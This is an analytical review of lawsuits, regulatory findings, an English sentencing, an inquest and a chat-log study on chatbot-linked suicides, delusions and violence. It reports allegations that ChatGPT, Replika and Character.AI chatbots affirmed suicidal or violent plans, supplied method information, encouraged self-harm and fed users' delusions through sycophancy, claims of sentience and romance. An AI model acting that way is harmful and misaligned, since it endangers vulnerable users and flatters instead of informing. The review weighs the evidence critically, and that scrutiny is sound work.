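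The Raines' amended complaint describes one exchange twice, and the shorter account leaves out context. In the opening summary, the Raines write that ChatGPT told Adam he didn't owe his parents his survival and then offered to draft his suicide note. In the longer excerpt, ChatGPT also writes, "I think you already know how powerful your existence is", and suggests a letter telling his parents that they had not failed. The longer version still shows a serious mishandling of a crisis, arguably a worse one because of its tenderness, but someone who read only the summary wouldn't know that ChatGPT had written the sentence about his existence. The summary also places the exchange five days before Adam's death, while the longer account places it one day before, a discrepancy that a timestamp would resolve.

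OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the first complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what to release.

An independent reader with the whole log could count how many of the messages in which Adam disclosed a wish to die received a reply that directed him to a person and gave him nothing dangerous. Neither side has offered that figure. The reader could also see who raised the subject each time and whether ChatGPT's replies changed after the February rule change. The reader could not tell from the log, or from any transcript, whether better replies would have saved him.

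### The other deaths by suicide

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had brought the first Character.AI cases, filed seven more suits against OpenAI. Four concern the deaths of Zane Shamblin (23), Amaurie Lacey (17), Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti (48). The two groups summarised every case in a petition asking for one judge to manage them all. The petition was published alongside the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026).

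The petition is a poor source on any one of these people. The lawyers attribute all four deaths to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". They use this explanation for Adam Raine too, although his parents' case is chiefly about a suicidal boy and his confidant. They give Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another, and they list a wrongful-death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* warns that the document is a "partisan presentation".

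The lawyers allege that ChatGPT's constant availability was "capable of supplanting human relationships". This claim is about the product, so each family would still have to show that the person they lost had withdrawn from other people. The phrase is part of a list of design features that appears word for word in the Raines' complaint, which Tech Justice Law helped write. As with the Character.AI suits, the repetition therefore isn't independent confirmation.

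All four families claim that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and Shamblin's parents claim it also broke the state's manslaughter law. These are civil claims that use criminal statutes to establish negligence. The word "deliberately" could be an obstacle, because the families would presumably need to show that the company or its staff had that intention, rather than find it in a language model's output.

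Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of her daughter Alice, a web developer in Montreal who died in 2025 at 24. Alice began using ChatGPT in 2023 to fix problems with computers and games consoles, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). The next year she started asking it about her suicidal thoughts, and it told her to contact a hotline or the emergency services. Carrier alleges that after OpenAI made the replies sound more human, the chatbot criticised Alice's partner and agreed with Alice that hotlines didn't help.

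Carrier's account allows a comparison of the same user before and after a change in the product, which most of the suits do not. The comparison is imperfect because Alice's life and health could also have changed over those months. OpenAI said that the version she used is no longer available. If the company has kept a copy, experts could give it Alice's messages many times to see how often it produced replies like the ones she received, and do the same with the earlier version.

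Carrier alleges that OpenAI's systems never sent Alice's conversations to a human reviewer, though Alice told ChatGPT more than a dozen times that she was suicidal. The Raines, by contrast, allege that the system flagged Adam's messages hundreds of times and that OpenAI did nothing.

The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe him as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They report that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the medical history is accurate, OpenAI couldn't cite earlier suicidal thoughts in its defence, as it did against the Raines. But some teenagers hide such thoughts from everyone, and the police's failure to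 find another cause doesn't show that the chatbot caused his death.

Mathias's father spoke of "a few conversations with ChatGPT over three months", while one of the lawyers spoke of months of conversations. If there were only a few, dependence is an unlikely explanation, and the case rests on the claim that ChatGPT persuaded him of an idea. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway allowed claims about design defects to proceed, but not claims about the ideas the app expressed. Her order doesn't bind a California court, but it may be part of why the Habibs' lawyers allege weak safeguards and a design that maximises engagement.

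### Delusion

Allan Brooks, 48, and Jacob Irwin, 30, are suing on their own behalf. According to the November petition, both had an "AI-related delusional disorder", and Irwin also had suicidal thoughts. The petition argues that chatbots can worsen an existing mental illness or help bring on a new one. These claims need different evidence. A plaintiff who says ChatGPT made his illness worse needs records of how ill he was before. If he says it brought on a new illness, he has to rule out that the illness was already starting, which is hard because early psychosis can go unnoticed for a long time.

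A Californian with bipolar disorder brought a case of the first type in July 2026. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he alleges that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, which drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI can point to his disorder as another explanation for the harm. But his doctors may also have records of earlier episodes, and if those were milder and shorter, they would support his case.

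Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October 2026, allege that they developed psychosis after using ChatGPT for several months. Both are recovering. Tech Justice Law writes that Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died and that Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Hill hoped to reach the dead person through ChatGPT, and Works apparently trusted it as a reference source. If their accounts are right, users can fall into a delusional spiral without seeing the chatbot as a companion, and safeguards aimed only at emotional attachment would miss people like Works.

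The table sets out how the plaintiffs in the suicide and delusion cases describe the use.

| User | Harm alleged | Use of ChatGPT, as the plaintiffs describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Dependence, isolation, suicide | Homework help, then a confidant |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | Suicide | Technical help, then a confidant, "best friend" and at times therapist |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | Suicide | Philosophical conversations; no friendship or romance described |
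| Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking, Joe Ceccanti | Delusional disorder, suicidal thoughts, death | The petition alleges dependence in general terms and describes no individual relationship |
| Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin | Delusional disorder; for Irwin also suicidal thoughts | As above |
| Mariah Hill | Psychosis | A way to reach a loved one who had died |
| Garrett Works | Psychosis | A source of information that he trusted |

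### Violence against other people

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Washington Post's *What ChatGPT said to a suicidal teen* (2025) describes a December 2025 suit alleging that ChatGPT led a man to kill his mother before killing himself. This appears to be the case that First County Bank brought in San Francisco on behalf of Adams's estate.

Unlike Adam Raine's case, the Adams case concerns someone else's conversations, those of her son, so OpenAI can hardly defend itself against her estate by citing her misuse of the product or her own earlier illness. Causation is harder to show, however, because her death resulted from another person's decision to kill. The estate would have to show that ChatGPT contributed to that decision and that OpenAI had reason to expect violence towards someone other than the user.

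OpenAI contested the second point after a woman sued in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

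A later suit concerns a woman in North Carolina. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the allegation that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing, then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him. This would be easier to check than most claims about violence, because the chat log would show whether ChatGPT wrote such a plan, and the messages before it should show whether the idea was hers. The log can't show whether her beliefs about her husband were false, because it contains only her account of the marriage.

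### A romantic bond with Gemini

Most of these suits concern ChatGPT. *Gavalas v. Google* reportedly concerns a man's romantic bond with Gemini, Google's general assistant, which would make it the closest parallel among the assistants to Sewell Setzer's attachment to "Dany". A general assistant comes without a romantic character, so the log of such a relationship should show whether the user asked for the romance and whether the assistant ever reminded him that it was an AI. The product would be more clearly at fault if the assistant started the romance than if it failed to set limits on one the user started.

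### One judge for the California cases

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition to coordinate the state cases. His order covered 12 suits, including the Raines' and First County Bank's, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, or JCCP 5431). Coordination puts one judge in charge of the steps before trial for all the cases, such as disputes over documents and witnesses. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim, and the cases can go to separate trials. Murphy found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, but that finding is not a judgment on whether the allegations are true.

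OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The order paused every case and barred new motions over discovery or the adequacy of the complaints until a coordination judge took over. The Raines had filed more than two months before anyone else in the group, so they had the most to lose from a delay.

Coordination could nonetheless produce better evidence than any family could afford alone. The petitioners expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts and to collect terabytes of data. All eight cases in their petition concern GPT-4o, so one set of internal documents could establish in every case how OpenAI trained and tested it. Those documents would bear mainly on whether GPT-4o can cause such harm and on what the company knew. Each family would still need medical records, witnesses and logs to show what happened in its own case.

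Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI over the Soelberg killings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Under the Colorado River doctrine, a federal court may in exceptional circumstances stand aside for a parallel state case. Seeborg found too little overlap between the federal and state cases, partly because the alleged harms differ and include violence against a third person as well as suicide.

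The distinction also affects the evidence plaintiffs need. A company's records about suicidal users may prove that it knew its chatbot sometimes mishandled them, but not that it knew a deluded user might attack his mother. Plaintiffs in the violence cases would have to look for separate warnings, such as earlier reports of threats or tests with paranoid users. The ruling also means two courts may examine the same deaths and reach different conclusions.

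The state proceeding has grown quickly. Carrier's lawyers counted 18 similar suits in it in June 2026, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits on 1 December. This growth is weak evidence that the harm is becoming more common, because the two groups behind the November suits wrote in their petition that they were already investigating dozens of other potential claims, and a family that reads about one case may look through a dead relative's chats for the first time. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law and its partners alone had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four on 14 October. Eight states sued the company on the same day.

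Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken charge of the coordinated cases, which now also name Microsoft as a defendant. In August 2026 he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). OpenAI had asked the public in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. That request is reasonable, though OpenAI itself holds many of those facts. Around the start of December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

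## Regulators, state attorneys general and criminal courts

No trial has yet tested the families' claims against Character.AI or OpenAI, but a few public authorities have decided facts in cases involving companion chatbots. Two of these decisions concern Replika, a companion app made by the San Francisco company Luka. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka over its handling of personal data, and a judge in England had to decide how ill a Replika user had been when he set out to kill the Queen.

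### Italy's fine on Replika's maker

In February 2023, Italy's data watchdog, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in the country because of specific risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). The Garante had started looking into the app on its own initiative after reading press reports. On 10 April 2025 it fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million and ordered the company to make its data processing comply with EU law.

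The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarised the decision in *AI*. According to the summary, the Garante found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis (a ground on which EU law lets a company use personal information) for processing users' data. It also found Luka's privacy policy inadequate. Luka said it excluded minors from the service, but it did not check users' ages at registration or afterwards.

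Luka later introduced an age check, but the Garante found in technical assessments that it was deficient too. This finding is the most relevant to harm because the authority examined how the product worked. Kentucky's attorney general similarly alleges that children can get past Character.AI's age restriction with a fake birthdate, but no court has decided whether that is true.

The Garante established that children could reach Replika, an app that offers users a virtual confidant, therapist or romantic partner. It made no finding about how many did so or whether the app hurt them, and it didn't need to, since a company can break data protection law without harming anyone. The 2023 suspension was a precaution based on "risks to children". The Garante has reserved the right to open a separate case about the AI system underneath Replika, but that case would also be about the legal basis for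 using data.

### The man at Windsor Castle

On Christmas morning 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, got into the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. On 5 October 2023, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in Broadmoor high-security hospital, and a further five on licence.

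Chail had joined Replika on 2 December 2021 and created a companion called Sarai. The *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) recount their exchanges. On 5 December Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December he asked if it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said it did not. On 17 December he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said that he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

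These replies are a clear case of crisis mishandling, because Chail had told the chatbot that he wanted to die and intended to kill. But Replika did not give him the idea of killing the Queen. Hilliard found that he had thought of it earlier in 2021, when he was not psychotic, and had applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, three weeks before he joined the app.

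Hilliard could not say when Chail's psychosis began, but thought September 2021 was the earliest possible time, so it may have started before Chail opened Replika. The judge accepted that by Christmas Day Chail believed he was talking to an angel through the app and would be with Sarai after death. Hilliard called the belief delusional and thought it reasonably possible that Chail's imaginary friends, who dated from childhood trauma, had reappeared in another form. If so, the app let Chail converse with an old fantasy, which could have strengthened it without having created it.

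Three psychiatrists gave evidence over six days, and two of them held similar views of the chatbot's role despite disagreeing about Chail's illness. Dr Brown, who oversaw his care at Broadmoor, diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. Brown thought that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai appeared to have given him. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, rejected that diagnosis and saw very little sign of psychosis in the chat, but thought the supportive programming may have reinforced Chail's intentions. Hilliard recorded both opinions without ruling on whether Sarai made the attack more likely. His task was to decide how responsible Chail was, which did not require such a ruling.

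Sarai's most plausible effect seems to be on the timing of the attack. Chail booked his train to Windsor on 22 December, the same day Sarai reassured him about going early. But the sentencing remarks do not show which came first, and he had already recorded a video on 21 December announcing the assassination.

The only influence that Hilliard attributed to Sarai was on Chail's decision to stop. On 11 December the chatbot had told Chail that his purpose was to live. Chail told police two months later that he had remembered this in the castle grounds and changed his mind, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he "abandoned his plan". The account comes from Chail alone, and it doesn't fit the other evidence perfectly. Chail said that he had walked up to the police, whereas the judge described an officer spotting him and beginning to approach. The same three weeks of messages include some in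 which Sarai urged him on and one that may have stopped him, so a lawyer could have quoted selectively to show either influence.

The judge's remarks are much better evidence than a complaint because he heard experts from both sides and explained why he preferred one view. But the evidence has gaps, since Chail did not testify and may have rewritten parts of his journal. Luka was also not a party to the case, so nobody was responsible for defending its product.

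### A teenager's inquest

Coroners in England investigate some deaths, and their inquests could in time become an important source on chatbots. *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'* (Government Events, 2026) explains that a coroner answers four questions: who died, and how, when and where they died. The coroner's questions do not include whether a company was to blame.

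Winchester Coroner's Court recorded the May 2025 death of teenager Luca Walker as suicide. According to Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, an automated news summary, police found digital evidence that at around half past midnight, before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life. Detective Sergeant Garry Knight told the hearing that Luca got past a prompt to seek help and that the chatbot then gave him information about methods. Officers also found 14 farewell messages on his phone. His parents had not known that he was struggling.

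If the summary is accurate, this is useful evidence of crisis mishandling, because the police recovered the exchange and had no stake in a lawsuit. But someone who asks such a question has probably already been thinking about suicide. The summary also describes no friendship or romance with ChatGPT, so the case may be more about access to dangerous information than companionship. OpenAI said it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct people to support.

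Coroners must also write a "prevention of future deaths" report if the evidence reveals a continuing risk of other deaths and someone ought to act on it. This power may matter more here, because it could let a coroner call for changes to a chatbot without first deciding that it caused the death.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can demand records that families and journalists would struggle to get. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to detail their child safety measures. It did not send an order to Luka. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

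The FTC (2025) asked the companies how they make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for negative effects before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits, what they tell parents, and what they do with personal information from users' chats. Full answers would help with several questions that outsiders can now only guess at, including whether any of these companies rewarded its model for keeping people talking. A company that tracked its users' wellbeing before and after a model change may have a better comparison than any family could put together.

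The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, so receiving one is not an accusation. The agency's questions are public, but as of early December 2026 it did not appear to have published a report from the study, and the public does not know how the companies answered.

The FTC's 2026 investigation is more pointed. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the general assistant Claude, over potential consumer protection violations. The investigation began in the summer, and the agency reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence. "Safety incidents" could also include many that don't involve people who confide in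 a chatbot, so the investigation may produce little about companionship.

Several states also began investigating Character.AI after a family brought a wrongful-death suit in 2024, and they identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). These are investigators' suspicions, which the company can still contest.

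### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand better safeguards. The group cited chatbot interactions that led to mental health struggles, self-harm and violence, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described the suit as the first chatbot harm case brought by any state.

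The state at first blacked out many of its specific allegations. Attorney General Russell Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, which Horwitz (2026) described in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. It quotes chats from 2025 in which one character insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended a dangerous way to lose weight, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-injury.

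Horwitz notes that it is unclear how these chats came about. If the state took them from the company's stored logs, real users received those replies. If investigators produced them with test accounts, they show what the app would write, but perhaps not what it wrote to any child. Kentucky says that at least some of the users were children. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to get similar replies in October 2026 and could not. Character.AI had introduced more safety measures by then, so the failed attempt is weak evidence about the 2025 version.

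The filing also quotes a March 2025 email to Character.AI's help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill "kid" and told them to kill themselves. The email is the user's account, which the company could compare with the chat log. Even if the user had misremembered the wording, the email would show when someone warned the company about this kind of reply, which a plaintiff needs in order to prove that the company knew.

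The states' count of more than 21 million US accounts comes from company records too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky also alleges in its *Complaint* that the company tracks usage by age group, including a group for children under 13. If so, the company could hardly say it did not know young children were using the app. Because users declare their own ages, the true number of children could be higher.

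Much of the case about the founders' state of mind relies on public interviews. In January 2023 Noam Shazeer compared the work to chemistry "in the days of alchemy" and said the fun part was to put something out and let people use it however they wanted. That April he said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These quotations suggest haste, but they are weaker evidence that he knew the app might harm children. The state says Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google had considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the April interview that the state quotes, he gave a milder explanation, saying that large companies worry about launching products "that can say anything" and have more to lose than a start-up.

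In response to the suit, Character.AI said it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety", according to WKMS (2026), a Kentucky radio station. The company did not immediately respond to Horwitz about the unredacted filing. Google again denied any role in developing the app.

Kentucky also tries to pre-empt a defence under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what other people post. It argues that the characters' words are the company's own output, because the company trained the model and controls its filters. The argument is reasonable, although users write many of the characters' descriptions and sample dialogue. But treating the replies as the company's own expression could make it easier for the company to claim that they are protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in the Garcia case.

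### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company separately in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that these eight states coordinated their suits, share lawyers and use long identical passages. Like the families' suits, they therefore do little to corroborate one another. The eight judges may still view the allegations differently, and discovery in any one case could produce documents relevant to all of them.

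The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that ChatGPT promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia and delusions. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. This part of the case is the most relevant to companion chatbot relationships, but the states also complain about poor tax advice, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. A state could win on one of those complaints without a court considering emotional dependence.

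The states cite whistleblowers, other internal critics and OpenAI's public admissions about its autonomous agents as evidence of what the company knew. OpenAI would find it hard to dispute its own admissions, but they concern agents rather than people who confide in ChatGPT. Whistleblowers can say what colleagues knew and which tests the company cut short, but they are less able to say what happened to a particular user. The states also attack the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, arguing that such measures create a false appearance of safety.

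OpenAI answered that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The states also allege that some of these protections are easy to get around.

### Why a state need not prove an injury

A state suing a company for deception can win by proving how the company behaved, without having to link the chatbot to a death as a bereaved family must. For example, a company might tell parents that its app is safe for 13-year-olds when its own tests show that characters often turn sexual with users who give that age. The company would have misled every parent who relied on that claim, including those whose children had only harmless conversations. A court could order the company to stop and impose a penalty without evidence that any child was injured.

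Kentucky's suit follows this pattern. The attorney general is suing on behalf of the state and its citizens generally, and asks the court to forbid further misleading or unfair practices. He is also seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). That penalty depends on how many violations there were and whether the company acted wilfully, so the state doesn't have to rule out an earlier depression or a family crisis as the cause of anyone's illness. Kentucky also alleges that the app is defective and that children were harmed, but a court could find that the company deceived parents without deciding those allegations.

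This difference affects how lawyers can use a transcript. In a family's case, they need to know who received a harmful reply and what happened next, whereas in a deception case the reply is evidence against the company's promise of safety even if the user didn't take it seriously or was an investigator.

The state still has to address how often harmful replies occur. Companies will say that no sensible parent takes "safe" to mean that not one reply in billions will be harmful. To answer that, a state would need internal test results, large samples of chats or a file of complaints like the one from March 2025. Researchers could use those records to measure how often the product behaves dangerously. They mostly can't do that with the families' cases, because each is built around one person's messages.

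A verdict for a state would be good evidence of what a company promised and how its product behaved, and possibly of what its staff knew. A loss for the state would not show that the product was safe, because a company that worded its promises carefully can win a deception case even if its chatbot has hurt people.

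## Chat logs of people who came to harm

Lawyers chose most of the chat messages that appear in the family lawsuits, and the public can't read the rest. In a study released in March 2026, Moore and colleagues analyzed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, 391,562 messages in all. They counted what the users and the chatbots wrote, which gives a much better picture than a few excerpts can. But they had no logs from unharmed users, which limits nearly every conclusion from the counts.

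### How a private chat becomes evidence

Relatives often find the chats first. They can take screenshots if they can unlock the phone, and they can usually download the chat history if they can log in to the account. Police can also recover chats from a device, as they did after Luca Walker's death.

Discovery should produce a fuller record, which may include hidden instructions and safety flags from the company's servers. Outsiders rarely read it, because courts often seal such material and a settlement can end the case before either side uses it in public.

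Living users can donate their logs, and researchers can ask them for the whole history and for permission to study it. Conversations exposed by a security breach or a carelessly shared link are a poorer source. Readers often can't tell who the user was, whether the text is complete or what happened next, and the user never agreed to have the conversation made public or studied.

Some people's logs are much more likely to become public than others'. A man who still believes he has discovered a new physics has no reason to report that a chatbot harmed him, so his log will probably stay private until he recovers or somebody finds it. A teenager who deleted her chats every night may leave no log at all.

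### What a log leaves out

An analysis of a full ChatGPT export can still miss part of a conversation. The export stores each conversation as a tree, which branches whenever the user asks for a different answer or rewrites an earlier message. Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch of each conversation to analyse, normally the one the user ended on. Suppose a man asks whether his theory is right, gets a sceptical answer, and keeps asking for another until ChatGPT calls the theory brilliant. The final branch would make the chatbot seem to have agreed at once, because it leaves out the earlier scepticism and his repeated requests for a different answer.

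The researchers also left out messages that ChatGPT hides from the user, such as system instructions and background context, although these can affect its replies. If a chatbot suddenly mentions a user's dead sister, the detail may have come from a stored note. An analyst who can't see the note can't tell whether the company's memory feature supplied it or the model produced it by chance.

Eight of the 19 participants sent PDF or Word files, from which the researchers could not recover the model version or the dates. Five of these files contained only one conversation.

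The largest gap in the logs is what happened in users' lives offline. The researchers had no medical records or official diagnoses. Journalists had checked the real-life events in some cases, and many participants gave matching accounts in a separate interview study, which makes it more likely that the events happened. But a log won't show that a user had stopped sleeping before the conversation turned strange unless the user mentioned it.

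### Who the 19 users were

Moore and colleagues recruited some participants through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred a few. The researchers thank Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI over his delusions, for helping connect them with participants, and OpenAI for a gift and computing credits. Neither tie discredits the counts. However, members of a support group have probably had unusually bad experiences and may have learned from one another how to describe them.

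Of the chats whose model the researchers could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that Adam Raine used. The findings may therefore not apply to dedicated companion apps such as Character.AI or Replika, although many of the people studied treated a general assistant as a companion.

One participant who was writing a screenplay grew attached to a recurring character and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters. Another first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. Someone else relied on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. One participant came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

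Several of these conversations started as ordinary work, which a complaint that quotes only the worst messages can't show. A company that tried to prevent harm by looking only for users seeking romance or mysticism would have missed the screenwriter.

### A language model as annotator

The researchers could not label every message by hand. After reading the logs, they wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or a chatbot might do in a single message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be sentient. They gave each message, with the three before it, to Google's Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to score from 0 to 10 how well a code fitted. A score of seven counted as a match for most codes, but the researchers required nine for those about self-harm and violence.

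To check the model, Moore and colleagues took 20 messages for each code, 10 that the model had marked and 10 chosen at random, and had three people label each one without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the 560 messages. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement that would happen by chance. Given how often the model and the humans each said yes, they would have agreed on about 49% of the messages even if their answers had been unrelated. They therefore achieved 29 of the 51 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.57 (0.566 before rounding), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The humans agreed with one another only slightly better, scoring 0.613 on a similar measure.

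The model's mistakes were mostly messages it marked but the human majority rejected. There were 116 of these, and only eight that the majority accepted but the model missed. Half of the sample consisted of messages the model had already marked, so the random half is a better guide to the whole collection. In that half, the model marked 49 messages and the human majority marked 25. Across all codes, the model may therefore have found about twice as many matches as people would have.

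### What the counts show

According to Moore and colleagues, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers calculated a rate for each participant and then averaged those rates, so a participant who submitted 125 messages counts as much as the one who submitted 121,415, nearly a third of the collection.

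The table gives some of the main counts. In the check, people reviewed marked messages, and the last column shows how many the majority accepted.

| What the model marked | Messages | Average share of that side's messages | Accepted by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 27,677 | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 50,613 | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 134,628 | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
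| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 75,450 | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 24,678 | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 45,086 | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates self-harm | 106 | under 0.1% | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot encourages or facilitates violence | 179 | 0.1% | 3 of 10 |

The finding that chatbots claimed sentience is the firmest, with at least five such claims in 18 of the 19 logs. But the code for these claims is broad enough to include "I love you", because the chatbot attributes an emotion to itself. One line of romantic role-play can therefore count under two codes.

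The figure for delusional thinking is less certain. The codebook excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology, but the model classified each message using only that message and the three before it. It could easily have labelled a user as deluded for continuing a science fiction story set up 50 messages earlier.

The researchers write in their introduction that more than 80% of chatbot messages carried at least one marker of sycophancy, but their chart caption gives more than 70%. Both figures depend on a broad definition, which includes restating what the user has said and giving emotional reassurance without praise, as a good nurse might. The claim that chatbots credited users or their ideas with historic or cosmic importance in 37.5% of messages is more alarming, but a majority of the human raters rejected most of the marked examples, and the raters often disagreed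 with one another about this category.

### Does romance keep people talking?

When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. One might conclude that romance keeps people talking, and a company that wanted more of its users' time would then have a reason to encourage it. But the calculation doesn't establish this. Moore and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

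log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

Undoing the logarithm turns b into a ratio, so a b of about 0.7 means twice as many messages remaining. The researchers included the last term, the fraction of the conversation completed, because earlier messages have more messages after them. But that fraction depends on the conversation's final length. At the halfway point, a 20-message conversation has 10 messages left and a 1,000-message conversation has 500, whatever the messages contain, so comparing messages at the same fraction mostly compares the lengths of their conversations. The result therefore shows that romantic messages tend to appear in long conversations, and it could look much the same if the romance began only after hundreds of messages.

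Romance may well prolong use, since a user who receives a declaration of love has a reason to reply. But long use may also lead to romance, because a person who chats for six hours has more time to drift into it from another subject, such as a screenplay. Loneliness could also cause both.

A few people could account for much of the pattern. Romantic messages made up 9.1% of the chatbot's messages in an average participant's log. But if chatbots wrote about half of all the messages in the collection, the 45,086 romantic messages would be about 23% of the chatbots' total, which would mean they came disproportionately from people with very large logs. The analysis widened its margins of error to allow for repeated messages from the same person, but it did not compare each person's romantic conversations with their other conversations.

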